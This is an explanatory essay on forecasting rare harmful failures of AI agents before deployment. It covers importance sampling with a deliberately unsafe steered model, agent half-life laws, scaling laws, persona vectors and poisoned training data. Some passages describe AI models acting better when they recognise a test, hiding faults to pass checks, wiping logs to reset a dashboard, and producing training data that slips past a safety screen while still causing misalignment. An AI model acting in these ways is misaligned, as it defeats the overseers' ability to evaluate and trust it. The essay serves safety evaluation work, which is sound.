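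The first step is much harder for an agent than for a chatbot. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed text, which takes a single forward pass. When they counted any answer containing useful instructions, they had to sample at least 100 answers per request. No fixed text covers all the ways the server agent could do serious harm, so the laboratory would have to repeat whole jobs. Running each of 1,000 jobs a hundred times would take 100,000 runs, a third of what plain random testing needs. Even then, if a job had a one in 10,000 chance of ending in serious harm, a hundred attempts would usually miss it.

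### Sampling from a more dangerous version

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to measure such small probabilities with less computation. They first showed how much a single attempt can miss by putting 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but it answered 74% harmfully at least once when it sampled words at random and had 10,000 attempts at each request.

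Their method is importance sampling, which means sampling from a process that produces the rare event more often and then correcting for the difference. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal values, which pushes it toward harmful answers. Each harmful answer from this version then counts in proportion to

probability that the original model writes it ÷ probability that the unsafe version writes it

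Suppose the server agent wipes a customer's records in one attempt out of 10,000, and the unsafe version does so in one out of ten. In 500 attempts, the unsafe version wipes the records about 50 times. If each of these counts as a thousandth of a failure, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Estimating this rate by running the original agent would take tens of thousands of attempts. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of brute-force testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

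This method needs fewer runs, but it requires the laboratory to deliberately create and run a less safe agent, which is a problem if the laboratory is already afraid to run its candidate. The risk is small with a chatbot of 8 billion weights. But if an agent is so capable that a single trial is dangerous, 500 runs of an unsafe version could easily be worse than 10,000 runs of the original.

Long jobs are also a problem for the method because its correction multiplies across every token. A 1% difference between the two versions at each token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about 20,000 after 1,000 tokens. A few unusual runs can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing the two versions or switching back to the original model partway through an answer. They give formulas for conversations with several turns, but tested the method only on single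 answers from models that don't reason before they reply.

### When the test jobs differ from the real ones

Both methods assume that customers' jobs come from the same distribution as the test jobs. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this is false, and they warn that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

Even innocent rewording can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, but the riskiest rewording raised this to 19%. A laboratory that tests only one phrasing of each task therefore learns little about how the model handles that task in general.

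Testing many phrasings works better. Angell and colleagues measured 30% of the rewordings and used them to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question in the 70% also had rewordings in the 30%. It would be much harder to forecast the server agent's behavior for a customer with an unfamiliar kind of server.

The agent can also cause a shift by recognizing that it is being tested. METR's *Notes*, a series of research updates from an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a November 2026 comparison of 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the test environment looked fake. If the server agent behaves better when it notices a test, its ten highest scores show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested,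 and extending the line from them will give an estimate that looks reliable but is too low.

### A half-life for agents

The server laboratory might be willing to run its candidate on one-hour jobs but not on jobs that last for days. A law proposed by Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, would let it extrapolate from one to the other. Ord used METR's results on a set of research-engineering tasks, where the length of a task is the time it would take a human. The results fitted a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of the task. The success rate is then

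2^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance.

Forethought's web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* gives one reason to expect such a law. A task is a series of steps, and a mistake at any step can end the attempt. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute, it will complete about half of 69-minute tasks and a quarter of 138-minute tasks.

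Under the law, an agent is reliable only on tasks much shorter than T, the typical headline figure. An agent with a T of 10 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 3.2 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes a new analysis of METR's data that found the hazard rate falling over the course of a task for every model. It used the Weibull distribution, which adds one number, k, to the law:

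success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the original law. If k is below 1, most failures come early. The estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and the estimate for humans is about 0.37. For an agent with a T of 10 hours, the difference is large everywhere except near 10 hours:

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
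| Longest task with 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Success rate on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

We would expect a declining hazard if the law leaves out some difference between tasks or between attempts, such as the server agent's two possible plans. An agent that gets through the first hour of a task probably has a task that suits it.

For a laboratory that runs only short jobs, the choice of k can matter more than the test results. Suppose the candidate completes 93.3% of one-hour jobs. Assuming a constant hazard, the laboratory would forecast that the candidate can complete half of 10-hour jobs, but with a k of 0.6 it would forecast the same success rate for 46-hour jobs.

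The data can't settle the question at high levels of reliability either. Ord notes that a third curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and predicts that the longest task with 99% success is about 20 times as long, which in the example means ten minutes instead of 31 seconds. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it is more plausible before seeing the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Forecasting one serious failure in 100,000 jobs would require the curve to be accurate at reliability levels far above 99%.

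These curves also measure failure to finish the task, not harm. The server agent could finish a job on time and pass every automatic check by hiding the fault. Automatic checks can also be too lenient when the agent isn't hiding anything. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

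Applying the law to stronger agents will require new tasks, because T can be estimated only from tasks that the agent sometimes fails. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities it tracks are becoming harder to measure.

### Scaling laws and the break of 2026

Before the candidate exists, the laboratory can extrapolate from smaller or earlier models. The best-established of these forecasts concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score these predictions. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results over a text. This average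 is called the loss, or log-perplexity. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30, so a lower loss is better.

A scaling law relates the loss to the computing power C used in training:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here E is the limit below which the loss can't fall, however much computing is used. Developers estimate E, A and α from small training runs. Suppose E is 1, and runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing reach losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The loss above E shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computing, from 2.00 to 1.60 to 1.28. The law then forecasts a loss of about 1.82 for a run with 10,000 units.

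Such forecasts can be very accurate. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a correct prediction of the model's final loss, based on runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. The prediction didn't require running GPT-4 as an agent, and the smaller models were far less capable.

Trends over time have proved less dependable. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, measured for all models on the same set of OpenAI's own code. It proposed the loss as a measure that AI companies could share when setting safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times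 as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 2% a year at the first rate and about 17% a year at the second.

A laboratory that had extended the earlier line would have badly underestimated the models of late 2026. The chart shows loss by date, while a scaling law predicts loss from training compute, so this error doesn't necessarily mean that a scaling law failed. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the models were better than their training compute implied or OpenAI used much more compute.

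gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, argues for a mixture of the two. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and caught up on computing power in a few large steps. That seems a plausible default explanation, but it would have been hard to turn into a forecast beforehand, since it depends on when one company would solve an internal engineering problem.

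The break could also be partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would affect the earlier part of the record if nobody corrected for it. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact, which is reasonable given the acceleration's size.

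A scaling law holds only for a fixed recipe, meaning a particular network design, training method and source of data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 to measure how much recipes had changed. Better data gave the same improvement as 12 times the computing power, and better designs gave the same improvement as 3.7 times. In the worked example, switching to a dataset with that 12-fold effect would reduce the part of the loss above the floor by about 21%, but a law based only on computing power would forecast no change. This kind of distribution shift is the greatest threat to scaling laws, and laboratories deliberately cause it whenever they improve their methods.

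### From loss to behavior

Even a perfect forecast of loss leaves out the later stages of training, including the reinforcement learning in which the server agent would pick up most of its habits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

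Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the same gap in reasoning models with public weights. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose over time at 52% of the speed of the leading models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. On these figures, someone who tracked only the loss would miss about half of the progress. It is unclear how well the figures apply to the leading companies' private models.

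Direct measures of capability also have breaks in their trends. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models. A single straight line best fit the fourth, which allowed a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like that. If so, a forecaster has to know what the next model will train on, as well as how earlier models scored.

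Safety evaluators already rely on this sort of extrapolation. In a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that further development would pose a low risk from the threats it had studied if trends held. It based this partly on an aggressive six-month extrapolation of the length of tasks that models could complete. METR could not rule out a significant break in the trend, for example from a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power. The caveat was sound, but the break in OpenAI's loss record is not evidence that the risk judgment was wrong.

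Predicting a model's goals from its capabilities is harder still. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A disposition to do harm might also appear without warning. Suppose three successive generations of server agents did serious harm in 1%, 0.5% and 0.25% of their jobs. Extrapolating gives about 0.125% for the next generation. But if the next agent is the first able to work out that wiping the logs resets the dashboard, its rate could jump to 5%. The earlier agents would show no sign of this, because their low rates were partly due to a lack of ability.

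### Traits in the training data

A laboratory could instead examine the data the candidate will be trained on. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a method that forecasts how fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) will change a model's character. They studied malice, flattery and a tendency to make up facts.

To find the vector for flattery, the researchers ask a model the same questions twice, once with instructions to flatter people and once with instructions not to. They average the network's internal values for each set of instructions and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of internal values, the same sort that Angell and colleagues add to a model to make it unsafe.

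To assess a dataset, they feed its answers to the model and measure how far, on average, the model's internal values lie along this direction. They repeat this with the answers the model would have given by itself. The difference between the two averages is the forecast. The comparison is needed because training a flattering model on equally flattering answers would change it little, even though the data contains a lot of flattery.

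Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, using datasets that ranged from openly malicious answers to subtly wrong mathematics. How far a model moved along a trait's direction during fine-tuning correlated with how strongly it showed the trait afterward, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The scores they calculated from the data before fine-tuning also predicted the traits well.

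Those correlations should be compared with a baseline well above zero, because using the direction for one trait to predict a different trait still gave correlations between 0.34 and 0.86. Bad data often makes several traits worse at once, so part of the method's success comes from detecting that a dataset is bad in some way. That would be a useful warning for the laboratory, but weaker evidence about which goal its agent will learn.

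In a more practical test, the researchers scored examples from a large collection of real conversations. Training on the high-scoring examples made models worse, even after another language model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. The scores therefore reflected something that a reader of the data could miss.

The method runs the earlier version of the model on the training questions and never runs the fine-tuned model. This is safe when the earlier version is a well-understood chatbot. The method helps less with the server agent, because most of that agent's training data won't exist until it has attempted its practice jobs. The laboratory could score that data only a batch at a time during training.

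Two results from late 2026 show how forecasts from data can fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude write training data for a small research model and practice against a safety screen. Given enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the screen and still made the small model misaligned. This is a severe kind of distribution shift, because the process that produced the data was searching for data the screen would miss. Ordinary datasets aren't produced that way, but AI models write more and more training data, and a model with a harmful goal might have a reason to search in the same way.

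In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that some harmful data had little effect when small models trained on it alone, but created a hidden behavior once the researchers added clean data that contrasted with it. A forecast that averages scores over examples assumes that adding clean data weakens the effect. If a dataset with an average score of 0.2 is mixed with nine times as much data that scores 0, the average falls to 0.02, so the trait is forecast to be about a tenth as strong.

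In terms of the commuting condition, an average score is a coarse description of a dataset, and two datasets with the same average can lead to different agents. The server laboratory could reduce the danger by scoring the exact mixture it plans to use and fine-tuning a small model on that mixture as a check. It shouldn't assume that datasets it has checked separately are safe in combination.

### Forecasting experiments that nobody has run

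In the remaining method, the laboratory describes two training plans to a language model and asks which would turn out better, without running the candidate or any related models. The language model was trained on thousands of papers about training, and it may have learned patterns that nobody has written down as a law.

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two machine-learning programs written for the same task would score higher. The models also received a checked description of the task's data. Across 18,438 comparisons, they were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

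An accuracy of 61.5% provides a little information. If the forecaster is equally accurate whichever plan is better, its prediction multiplies the odds in favor of the plan it chooses by 0.615 ÷ 0.385, or about 1.6. A laboratory that gave plan A a 30% chance of being better would raise this to about 41% if the forecaster chose plan A. This is too little evidence to justify releasing an agent, but a prediction takes almost no compute compared with a training run, so even a small advantage could help a laboratory decide which plans to try first.

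Average accuracy can also understate how useful a forecaster is, because many pairs are nearly tied and the laboratory's choice between them matters little. Jones and colleagues used their extreme-value forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack requests. They chose correctly 63% of the time overall, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. The server laboratory cares most about large differences, such as a failure rate of one in 1,000 against one in 100,000, and a language model might predict those better than small ones.

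It is unknown whether the forecaster would do the same for harm. Machine-learning programs have scores that anyone can check, and the forecaster has seen many similar programs with their results. There are far fewer published records of which training plans produced agents with harmful goals, and almost none for agents more capable than today's. The forecaster would therefore have the least relevant data on the plans the laboratory most wants to ask about.

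A laboratory could at least test its forecaster on ordinary cases by hiding the results of its own past experiments and scoring the forecaster's predictions of them. The experiments should have ended after the forecaster's training data was collected, so that it can't simply remember the results. The laboratory should also check how the forecaster reaches its predictions. A model with time to reason might compare the two plans in general terms, or it might write out what the agent produced by each plan would think during a job. The second approach could be more accurate for an unfamiliar plan, but the laboratory would again be using a language model to simulate the candidate agent's thinking.
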